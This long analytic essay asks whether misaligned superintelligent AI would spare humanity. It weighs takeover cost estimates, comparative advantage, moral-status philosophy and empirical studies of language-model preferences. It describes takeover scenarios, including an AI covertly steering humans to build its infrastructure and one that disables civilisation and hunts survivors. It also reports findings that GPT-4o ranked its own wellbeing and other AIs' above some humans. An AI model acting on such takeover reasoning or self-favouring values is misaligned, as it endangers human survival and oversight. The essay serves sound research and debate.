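Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth with the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. That share of $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the size of the solar system will protect humans even from an AI that doesn't care about them, and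 his argument works against them. He also points out that size wouldn't matter much to an AI that did care. All living human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Christiano claimed both that sparing people would take few resources and that an AI would probably want to spare them, at least slightly. The comparison with Arnault applies only to someone with no such desire.

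An AI might also want the Sun for its mass. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as holding the vast majority of the matter within four light years, all of it potential material for computers. To spare humans, the AI would have to light Earth artificially or leave the Sun intact, because leaving a gap for sunlight wouldn't help if it took the Sun apart. Giving up one star would be a small loss for an AI that can reach the rest of the Milky Way, which has more than a hundred billion stars.

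All these figures assume an AI with resources far beyond Earth. At first, all its mines, factories and power stations would be on Earth, so reserving half the planet for people would mean giving up half of everything it had. Its industry could also make Earth uninhabitable long before it built anything around the Sun. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI ran its factories on fusion and doubled their power use every year from today's level, they would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun within thirteen years. The climate would become unlivable well before that. Christiano thinks this kind of damage is a much more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere.

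To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to hold back until it could move its industry into space. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by something closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates that a patient AI planning to use the resources of many galaxies over billions of years would lose well under a billionth of what it will eventually have.

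How much an AI would lose by sparing humans depends heavily on its patience. If it values everything 1 per cent less for each month it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it 1 per cent of all it cares about, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Rivals can also make delay more damaging to the AI. If two AIs of equal size both double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, the one that paused will be half its rival's size from then on, and its share of their total will drop from a half to a third.

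| Situation of the AI | Approximate cost of sparing humans |
|---|---|
| Collects all the Sun's light, has no rival | 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy |
| Patient, has no rival, waits a month | Under a billionth of its eventual resources |
| Discounts the future by 1 per cent a month, waits a month | 1 per cent of everything it values |
| Has an equal rival, both double monthly, waits a month | A third of its share |

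The last two rows are invented, but they show why two people can correctly accept the figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion and still disagree about whether anyone would survive the first decade.

Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there is about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another or never get around to something so minor, as human organisations often don't. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth wipes out humanity at 15 per cent. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and a small chance that the AIs actively want people dead, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of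 extinction overall and expects about half of the people now alive to die.

He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he says he ran out of time to defend the 85 per cent, the figure that most needs a defence. A reader who found the structure of his reasoning reasonable gave AIs at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance of caring even a little. Replacing the 85 per cent with that estimate leads to a conclusion close to Soares's.

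### Caring a little, in the wrong way

In Greenblatt's calculation, an AI's motivation to keep people alive is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think an AI could have many faintly human preferences, none of which amounts to wanting living people to flourish.

Their example is what humans would do with nature if they could. Many people want to preserve the environment, but given the power, they might well remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with some fondness for humans might likewise alter them. It might take "people getting what they want" to mean granting every wish, even one that destroys the species. It might decide that physical bodies take up too much room, copy everyone's brain into a simulation and let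 whoever first masters the system rule there for ever. The two writers don't predict any of these outcomes, but offer them as examples of the many ways an AI could care slightly about people and still harm them.

A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), another of Soares's posts, described the dispute similarly. One side expects an AI that cares a tiny bit about being nice and lets humans carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. The other expects an AI that has strong opinions about how human society should look and would change it in ways about as bad as murder. The commenter leaned towards the first view, because respecting someone's preferences often involves leaving them some autonomy. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to understand that people don't want to die.

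That seems right about survival. Killing everyone would badly misjudge what people want, and an AI that cared even crudely about their preferences should be able to avoid it. But survival guarantees very little else. Greenblatt notes that an AI barely motivated to spare people could let its industry boil the oceans while it kept them in a shelter, which would take far fewer resources than preserving Earth. This would be a minimal form of the outcome called captivity with care.

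An AI that cares a little about humans could also kill them for the sake of something it wants more. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) asks how many of a person's children would have to be facing starvation before that person killed a dog for meat. Most people who would do it care about dogs at least a little. The commenter adds that a "sliver of kindness" is compatible with any human character from Buddha to Stalin.

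### Trade and the living wage

People who hope humans could produce enough to support themselves often appeal to comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its advantage is larger in some tasks than in others. IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* illustrates this with an executive who writes better emails than her assistant but still employs the assistant because her time is worth more on other work. The economist Noah Smith, who has also compared living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger, uses the principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that most people might keep well-paid work even if AI became better at every task.

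To illustrate the principle, suppose that in a day one copy of an AI can design 100 circuits or inspect 200 cables, and a person can design one circuit or inspect 20 cables. The AI is better at both jobs, but the person is only ten times worse at inspecting and a hundred times worse at designing, so the person should inspect cables. Twenty inspections save the AI a tenth of a day, in which it can design ten more circuits. The AI could give the person up to ten circuits in return without losing anything, and the person gains from receiving more than the one circuit they could have designed alone.

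Keeping the person alive also takes resources. Suppose the land and power that supply one person's food, water and heating could instead run another copy of the AI, which would design 100 circuits a day. In an open market, the person, who earns at most ten circuits a day, would have to outbid offers of up to 100 for those resources. The person would starve, even though both sides would still gain from every trade they made, as Ricardo's principle predicts.

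*On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what anyone earns. It points out that about a billion people in Africa already can't afford a healthy diet, despite the world's many opportunities for trade.

The example does depend on people and AIs needing the same scarce inputs. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* is more hopeful, arguing that human work is limited by time and AI work by computing power, and that these limits are different enough to keep people employed. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* adds that, on the simplest models, wages would rise after machines learned to do everything, because people would be as physically capable as before and have richer trading partners. This is plausible while energy and land are plentiful. But Smith himself recognises that people could lose out if they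 had to compete with AI for something scarce, such as energy, as *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* notes in reply to him. An AI that kept building more factories would make energy scarce for everyone else.

Horses show what can happen when a worker costs more to keep than the work is worth. According to a passage quoted in *Will we ever run out of new jobs?*, the number of horses and their relatives in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that people are in a better position than horses because they have a comparative advantage in new and complex tasks. That argument was reasonable for the automation of the time, but it offers little reassurance about superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds people at research and planning.

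People have one advantage over horses, which is that they own things. In the example, a person who owned the land could keep living there without earning anything, as long as the AI respected their ownership. But Ricardo's principle assumes that neither party seizes what the other has. An AI that could take the land would get 100 circuits a day from it, ten times the most it could gain by trading with its owner. Yudkowsky makes this point with the European settlement of the Americas. The settlers could have traded peacefully with the people already living there, but those people's labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land was.

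### The record of coexistence

Another argument for survival comes from biology. Species with conflicting interests seldom exterminate each other, and far more often cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find it easier to hunt rodents among the monkeys. Humans could wipe out bees but want them to pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and people generally ignore plankton.

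Optimists conclude that a misaligned AI would probably treat people in one of these ways. They argue that the old patterns would apply even to something as powerful as a superintelligence. Greater ability, in their view, makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as extermination, so it gives no reason to expect more exterminations than before.

The comparison leaves out what the stronger party gives up by keeping its distance. A diver can avoid jellyfish by swimming somewhere else, but a farmer who wants to spare a forest's animals has to do without the field, which becomes more valuable as the farmer's tools improve. So in a dispute over land, a more capable party can have more to lose by holding back. Human history fits this pattern much better than a constant rate of catastrophe. People with stone tools wiped out some large animals, but people with chainsaws and tractors threaten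 far more species, most of which they have never thought about.

Many of the peaceful relationships on the long list are also like the one with plankton, in which humans have had little use for the weaker species' habitat. But an AI that needs power and minerals on Earth would want the places where people live. Many animals avoid fights because even the winner might be injured. That deterrent would weaken as an AI stopped depending on human workers.

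Cooperation has better prospects than these objections suggest, because people can talk. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose essay on trading with ants helped prompt Soares's post, thinks humans don't trade with ants mainly because they can't explain what they want. If they could, they might well trade with ants for work such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks. People could negotiate with an AI from the first day. But communication makes a bargain possible without guaranteeing it. *Comparative advantage and AI* observes that people may decide to exterminate mosquitoes once they have the means, and might do so even if mosquitoes could trade.

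### Useful servants and farmed humans

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks people are too useful for an AI to discard. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), a book extract published by Live Science, he imagines that a moderately clever AI would want humanity to build more power stations, chips and rare-earth mines, and to think that this was its own idea. He remarks that humans are already doing it, and quite cheaply. He also thinks AI would prefer space to a wet planet and would have no reason to compete for this one.

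Stock is right that AI still depends on human workers. But he also describes how an AI might get rid of people if it ever wanted to. It would wait about a hundred years while humans built robots that could do everything, then switch itself off. Within months, 95 per cent of people would be dead because nobody would remember how to live without the machines. The AI would then turn itself back on and hunt down the survivors. Stock doesn't believe in this scenario and presents it as far-fetched, but in it the AI no longer needs human workers because they have built their own replacements.

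Farmed humans would be easy to replace too. The farms that Rise for Animals fears would have to produce something the AI wanted. Human bodies are useless as a source of power, since they give off about 100 watts and need at least as much in food. Growing that food would also be an inefficient use of sunlight, because crops capture around 1 per cent of it and solar panels around 20 per cent. Human labour would have to compete with robots. An AI that wanted to study people might keep some alive for a while, but it could also record what it needed and stop, or work with scanned brains. The book supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* states the general objection that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

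People farm chickens because they want to eat chicken, and so far raising live chickens is the cheapest way to get it. A superintelligence would keep a permanent human farm only if it wanted something that required living humans. It could acquire such a want in training, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of material about people and might pick up strange preferences about them. Greenblatt includes this possibility in his estimates, along with the possibility that someone threatens to harm humans to extort a being that cares about them. He thinks either could lead to outcomes worse than death, but he considers both unlikely.

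Forced labour during a takeover is more plausible. An AI that controlled weapons and money but didn't have enough robots would have a use for human workers and no reason to treat them well. The exploitation would possibly last for years and would end once the AI had enough robots. Indifference by itself therefore gives some reason to fear temporary servitude and much more reason to fear displacement. It gives almost no reason to fear humans being farmed for generations, because an AI that did this would have to be very interested in humans.

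### What each side has to assume

In September 2024, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* described the dispute between Soares, Yudkowsky and Christiano as unresolved. The dispute will probably stay unresolved as long as it depends on the goals of a machine that doesn't exist.

Soares and Yudkowsky need two assumptions to argue that an indifferent AI would cause human extinction. The first is that at least one powerful AI will always have a use for more resources. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts would have no reason to take the sunlight people depend on. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. That is persuasive about what companies want, and one ambitious AI would be enough to cause extinction unless other AIs stopped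 it. The second assumption, which is harder to defend, is that the AI's concern for living people will be zero, or too small or too distorted to save them, even though it learned what it knows from people. Soares believes that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it. Christiano answers that preferences formed by a messy process tend to be messy, and that he can't think of any intelligent system that would reliably have no concern at all.

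The optimists have to assume that an AI would care at least a little about the people who are actually alive, and that this concern would persist while the AI redesigns itself and builds successors. Competition could erode it, because an AI that devotes no resources to humans will grow slightly faster than one that devotes a few. The concern also has to be strong enough during the early years, when sparing people requires the largest sacrifice. An AI that gave human survival a millionth of the value of everything else it wanted would leave a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth, since it would value human survival two thousand times as much as the lost energy. But the same AI would let everyone die to avoid falling a month behind an equal rival.

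## Whether greater intelligence would justify ranking humans lower

Soares and Christiano disagree about how much an AI would happen to care about people. But an AI might also use moral reasoning to work out how much each kind of being matters, and conclude that humans matter less than it does.

An AI that ranked humans lower on moral grounds would consider the people who drink from a town's river and count their deaths as a loss, but drain it anyway because it thought something else was worth more. An indifferent AI would drain the river without considering them at all. People could at least argue with the first AI, but its makers would find it harder to call it misaligned, especially if they had asked for an AI that does what is right.

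The question is about moral status, the degree to which a being's interests count morally for their own sake. A rock has none, and most people think a chicken has some and a human far more.

### The consistency argument

Hinton's remark about chickens hints at an argument with three premises:

1. Humans may override animals' interests, for instance by killing them for food.
2. They may do this because they are more intelligent than animals.
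3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence by a similar margin.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence may override human interests. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to reject at least one of them, and animal advocates generally hope it will be the first.

The simplest way to deny that greater intelligence would justify ranking humans lower is to say that humans outrank animals just because they are human. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that if species determines rank, beings of a new and superior species could claim a higher rank for the same reason. He also finds it odd that anyone would need a biologist to find out who matters more.

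A more modest version is that people may favour their own kind, as parents favour their children, without claiming that humans matter more from a neutral standpoint. This could justify people defending themselves against an AI, but it gives the AI no reason to spare them. If loyalty to one's own kind is a good reason, the AI could have the same loyalty to other AIs.

People don't apply the second premise consistently. McMahan thinks most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. Nobody proposes doing this to a human whose mental abilities are no greater than a chimpanzee's, even to save several lives. He thinks no one has yet explained how both judgements can be right.

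Two hard cases help compare the main replies to the argument. One is a choice between a single superhuman mind and a thousand ordinary people. The other is a choice between a human infant and an adult chimpanzee, which can do far more than the infant. The second case tests whether people will still choose by intelligence when doing so counts against a human.

### Equal consideration of interests

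In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer denies that intelligence determines moral status. He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton surpassed others in understanding but "was not therefore lord of the property or persons of others". Singer asks how greater intelligence can entitle humans to exploit animals if it doesn't entitle one human to use another. He argues for equal consideration of interests, which means that the same amount of pain matters equally whoever feels it. By this principle, greater intelligence alone wouldn't give a superintelligence the right to use people.

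Giving equal weight to equal interests may not protect people, because a superhuman mind might have more at stake. Suppose we must choose between saving a thousand people and saving one such mind. The people have 40 years left each, or 40,000 years in total, while the mind could look forward to 100,000 years that are just as good. Someone who weighs equal interests equally and adds them up will save the mind. Singer accepts something close to this, writing that the replacement of humans by other conscious, intelligent life "is not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". If the mind feels nothing, however, it has no interests in Singer's sense, and even one person would outweigh it.

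Equal consideration gives an infant's pain and a chimpanzee's pain the same weight, and it doesn't automatically favour the infant when one of them must die. *Some animals are more equal than others*, a reply to Singer, argues that infants pose a problem only for their first two years or so, since a normal three-year-old speaks and reasons far better than any ape. That makes the problem smaller, but most people would still save a one-year-old without hesitation.

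Adults couldn't defend their status against a superintelligence by appealing to what they will become, as many people would to explain why the infant counts for more, because adults have already grown up. That defence also leaves out people with severe and permanent cognitive disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* warns that if intellect partly justifies how we treat living beings, it may be acceptable to treat these people in ways that would be unacceptable for others. That is a strong reason to doubt the second premise, whatever one thinks about AI.

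### A threshold above which all persons are equal

Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that mental capacities affect moral status only up to a threshold. He defines a person as a being that can act on reasons, answer for what it does and hold others to account. In his view, all persons have the same moral status, however well they reason. Similarly, a country may require voters to be 18 but doesn't give 36-year-olds a second vote.

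In a passage that McMahan quotes, Buchanan writes that a human enhanced by technology would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral ...". The same would presumably apply to an AI, if an AI could be a person at all. The superhuman mind would then have the same moral status as each of the thousand people, so it would have no claim to come before all of them, and it would not be justified in sacrificing even one of them merely for its own benefit.

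Infants are a much harder case for this view. They can't answer for their actions, so they fall below the threshold, as chimpanzees do, unless Buchanan's defenders go back to counting species or potential.

Critics also ask why the highest threshold should lie just below normal human adults. McMahan calls a similar picture "too congenial to be true" and suspects favouritism. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, reports the philosopher Stan Husi's objection that nobody has justified the threshold view's asymmetry, in which losing enough rationality greatly reduces a being's status but gaining any amount leaves it unchanged.

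Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, uses the example of a Spanish school to describe a different kind of threshold. The school puts students of rather different ability in its intermediate class and treats them alike, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. All human persons might likewise have equal moral status because they are in the same class, but there could still be a higher class.

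Buchanan's emphasis on accountability gives him a partial answer. A person can demand reasons from a more intelligent being and understand at least some of them, whereas a chicken can't demand any. That looks like a difference in kind, and it remains even if one side becomes much better at reasoning. The answer would be less convincing if the AI's reasons became too complicated for people to follow. A trained dog is also accountable in a small way, and an AI might see human accountability as not much greater.

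Equal status might also leave people with little influence. According to Gray, Buchanan compares ordinary and enhanced people to players of Go Fish and players of bridge. The bridge players may reasonably exclude the others, who can't contribute to their game. If the game is running a society, the less able group could lose its say in decisions while keeping its rights, a position close to that of captive animals that are well cared for.

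### Beings above persons

McMahan accepts that there could be ranks above ours. He imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He argues that few people really believe anyone is inviolable in all circumstances. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if there is no other way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing that person. Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

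On those figures, nobody could justify killing the superhuman mind to save the thousand people. But the difference in rank is small. If saving 900 supra-persons matters as much as saving 1,000 humans, each supra-person counts for about 1.1 humans, and even the figure of 2,000 makes a supra-person count for only two. People treat chickens as if they counted for almost nothing. McMahan's argument therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence could treat humans as humans treat chickens, even though his supra-persons are further above us than we are above chimpanzees.

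McMahan agrees with Buchanan that having more of the capacities people already have may not raise a being's status. A supra-person would probably need a new capacity, and he finds it difficult to imagine what it would be. One of his suggestions is the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view, though he says that his speculations "prove nothing". An AI could easily be superintelligent without anything like this ability, because superintelligence concerns only cognitive work.

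Agar is more confident. He counts three ranks so far, occupied by rocks, sentient animals and persons, and thinks the vast range of possible minds above ours probably contains a fourth. He expects that humans could not describe what would put a being in that rank, since anyone who fully understood the relevant kind of reasoning could reason that way. So he recommends deferring to sincere beings who reason better, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

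Both steps of the argument are weak. Three examples don't establish a pattern, particularly when the first difference is between feeling nothing and feeling something, and the second is between feeling and reasoning about what to do. More of the same reasoning isn't obviously another difference of that kind. Mathematicians have nothing to gain from the value of 0.999…, whereas a superintelligence that ruled on its own rank would have a stake in the answer. Agar does require sincerity, but people might have no way to check it.

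Agar distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which sacrificing someone prevents a disaster, from supreme opportunities, in which it produces a great benefit. Most people would let a few nuclear plant workers die to save a town. They wouldn't allow lethal experiments on people to cure a disease, but they do allow them on rhesus monkeys. Agar thinks humans may be exempt from being sacrificed for such benefits only because nobody ranks above them. If so, the arrival of "post-persons", his name for beings of higher moral status, would end that exemption.

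He doubts that humans would get much in return. Monkeys in research on Parkinson's disease don't get the resulting treatments before human patients do. He also suggests that post-persons might use ordinary humans in medical research because the two groups would be closely related. That reason applies to enhanced humans, his main subject, but not to AI, since software doesn't catch human diseases.

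Agar concludes that nobody should create post-persons. He assumes that they would behave perfectly and take from humans only what morality allows, so humans couldn't complain about how they were treated but could still complain about the decision to create post-persons, which nobody was obliged to make. This is an unusual argument against building a superintelligence, because it would apply even if engineers could make it moral.

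McMahan notes that if supra-persons would outrank us, this strongly suggests that moral status depends on mental capacity, and by that measure the chimpanzee outranks the infant. Gray avoids this result by linking status to vulnerability. He expects enhanced beings to gain direct control over their own mental states, which would make them less vulnerable and put them below ordinary humans. On that view, the thousand people would easily take priority over the superhuman mind, and the helpless infant would probably take priority over the chimpanzee. Most people want these verdicts, but the view also seems to imply that a woman who learns to control her fear starts to matter less.

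### Whether a more intelligent agent would be kinder

Some people think kindness grows with intelligence, so a superintelligence would treat humans well whatever their rank. Roman Yampolskiy's earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), describes the argument that humans became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually, so a superintelligence should be even more benevolent. The history is partly right, since over the last 250 years many countries abolished slavery, gave women the vote and passed laws against cruelty to animals.

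The hope also has a plausible mechanism. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argued that reasoning itself pushes people towards impartiality. A person who has to justify a rule to others can't just say that it benefits "me" or "my tribe", and once people start asking for reasons, it is hard to stop where it suits them.

Yampolskiy replies with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent agent can have almost any goal. An AI could follow every step of Singer's reasoning and predict exactly what a good person would do, without wanting to do it. The argument moves people because they already care about justifying themselves to others, and because those they excluded could strike, protest and vote. An AI might not care about justifying itself, and perhaps nobody could put pressure on it. The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence and cruelty can go together, but we can't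 infer from it how often they will in systems that learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of moral argument.

The treatment of animals is the most relevant test of the historical claim, and it counts against it. The same societies that widened their moral concern also invented factory farming. McMahan points out that people in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long suffering, for what he considers a trivial difference in the pleasure of a meal. According to an essay published by Singularity Weblog, most people who work in slaughterhouses are not sadists, and humans often think of themselves as animal lovers. The essay raises the possibility that a superintelligence would condemn how humans treat animals. That would be good for farmed animals, but not necessarily for the people who eat them.

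### When wide moral concern counts against humans

Impartiality could itself be dangerous to humans. Suppose developers teach an AI to care about every being that can feel, and also to save a person before a dog. The AI might conclude from these lessons that beings with richer minds take priority. It would then give reassuring answers to questions about dogs, hospitals and charity, because humans have the richest minds in all of those cases. The danger would appear only once the AI could build a mind it ranked above humans.

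If the resources that keep one person alive could support a mind with ten times as much well-being, an AI that cared only about total well-being would count each living human as a loss of nine people's well-being. It might not kill anyone, but it might give humans as little thought as dam planners give the squirrels in a valley, and see no reason to set aside much for them.

Buchanan's threshold would prevent the AI from ranking its creations above people, but the AI could still fill the world with as many minds as possible that only just qualify as persons. Digital minds might also split and merge, which would make persons hard to count. One proposed remedy is to commit an AI specifically to humanity's survival, much as a government defends its own citizens without claiming they are worth more than foreigners. This would make humans safer, but it would also build in the kind of favouritism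 that Singer calls speciesism.

Some prominent people in AI have made the same accusation. The New York Times reported that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for worrying that machines would destroy humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, since humans also succeeded earlier forms of life.

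Soares and Yudkowsky answer the accusation in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They say they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object to rushing because they expect a superintelligence built that way to kill everyone and put nothing of value in their place. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. In Soares's 2023 parable, an unfeeling AI burns humans and aliens for fuel and covers galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, with nobody there to watch.

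This is a good reply to Sutton and Page, whose view is attractive only if the successors have lives worth living. But it rests mainly on a prediction about machines, and that prediction could be wrong. If the successors turned out to be conscious and happy, Soares and Yudkowsky would still call the killing of humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". To defend that judgement, they would need a principle that forbids killing people to make room for better lives, and adding up interests doesn't provide one.

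## How current AI systems weigh human interests

Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can ask existing AI systems whose lives they would save. Most of this research uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then trains it further to act as a helpful assistant.

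Some of the experiments bear on Soffes's argument that AI could learn from human writing to rank beings by intelligence. Sam Tucker of Open Paws, quoted by Rise for Animals, shares this worry. If current models have learned such a ranking, they should favour the more intelligent of two beings even when the less intelligent one is human.

### From forced choices to a scale of value

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders, because models sometimes pick the same letter whatever it stands for.

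A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. To allow for this, the researchers used a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It treats the value of each outcome, called its utility, as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model picks outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

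Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 unit apart and both spreads are 1 unit, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the model's choices.

No numerical scale could represent the choices of a model that preferred a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three options produced circular preferences like these. Such scales also fit the choices of newer systems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the scales correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit them.

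A model's answers to one type of question are orderly, but it is less clear whether the model would act on them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 per cent of the time when they could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. These choices were still only answers, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, as its title indicates, reports a gap between such rankings and behaviour.

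### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most famous results of *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people in each group and found that utility usually grew with the logarithm of the number:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of lives at which both groups have the same utility. If the groups have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power (b₂ − b₁)/a. A difference of 2.3a between the b values therefore means a tenfold difference in lives, so a modest shift in a model's answers can change the rate a great deal.

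By this method, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. American lives ranked below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. If someone asks the model outright, its answer may be that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's. In the model's calculated preferences, its own wellbeing also ranked above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems ranked above that of some humans.

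The ranking of countries is weak evidence that the model values people less for being poor or powerless, because such a model would be unlikely to rank Pakistanis above Americans. But the ranking does suggest that training can produce preferences about human lives that the developer presumably never asked for, which is worrying in itself.

The finding about GPT-4o's own wellbeing is closer to what people fear, but it depends on how the model interprets "you". When a reader reran parts of the study on the smaller GPT-4o-mini with several wordings, that model valued healthy years for "you" much more than healthy years for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". It may have been answering as a person would, rather than treating "you" as an AI.

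The same reader noticed that the original questions didn't say what would happen to the people in the other option. A model choosing between 500 people saved in one country and 600 in another could treat the question as asking which news it would rather hear. When the reader spelled out who would die under each option, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. A co-author of the study replied that the team had meant to ask which news the model would prefer, and that the two wordings describe different states of the world. He also said the rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering.

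That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it removes most of the reason to find the results alarming. "GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person" describes a decision with victims, but the original questions didn't describe such a decision.

### How much depends on the question

Forcing a model to choose can also create a ranking where there was hardly any preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked about the value of lives in different countries using a five-point scale, with a midpoint for valuing lives equally, and a four-point scale with no midpoint. The ratings were fairly uniform across countries on the first scale but formed a hierarchy on the second.

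Language models often give a neutral answer when allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of questions about their stated preferences, depending on the model.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argue that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter even when the options are swapped, so averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 split. This method detects complete indifference but can mistake a faint leaning for a firm preference. Someone repeatedly forced to choose which of two strangers to save might always pick the younger one and look completely decided, but might still object to the suggestion that a young life is worth ten old ones.

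The original study also found that its results held up under translation into other languages, typing errors, new labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated computer code. None of those changes gave the model a different task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task by giving five models choices between 50 outcomes, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

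The broad order of values hardly changed between contexts. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order, and models generally ranked saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt. But the exchange rates between outcomes varied a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled from one context to another.

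Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was the most sensitive of the five. When it was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts for none. (Preventing AI self-modification isn't an obviously selfish aim, since people who worry about AI might want the same thing.)

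Trhlik and colleagues didn't establish whether the context changed the model's own preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. The second explanation would make the results less sinister but wouldn't make the model much safer to rely on. An AI that runs a hospital or a power grid also works in a particular context, and a developer who had tested it only with questions that lacked that context wouldn't know how it weighed lives there.

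These criticisms undermine the exact figures more than the general finding. GPT-4o has no fixed exchange rate between Japanese and American lives. But the models' answers consistently rank human survival far above money. A system indifferent to people would have no reason to answer that way unless it was imitating what people say.

### Humans, pigs and clever chimpanzees

Comparisons between humans and animals test Tucker's worry more directly. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models questions that psychologists had previously asked people. In one set, two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. When one boat carried a human and the other carried dogs or pigs, the models nearly always chose to save the human, even over 100 animals. They favoured humans more strongly than American adults did, and adults favoured humans more than children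 did.

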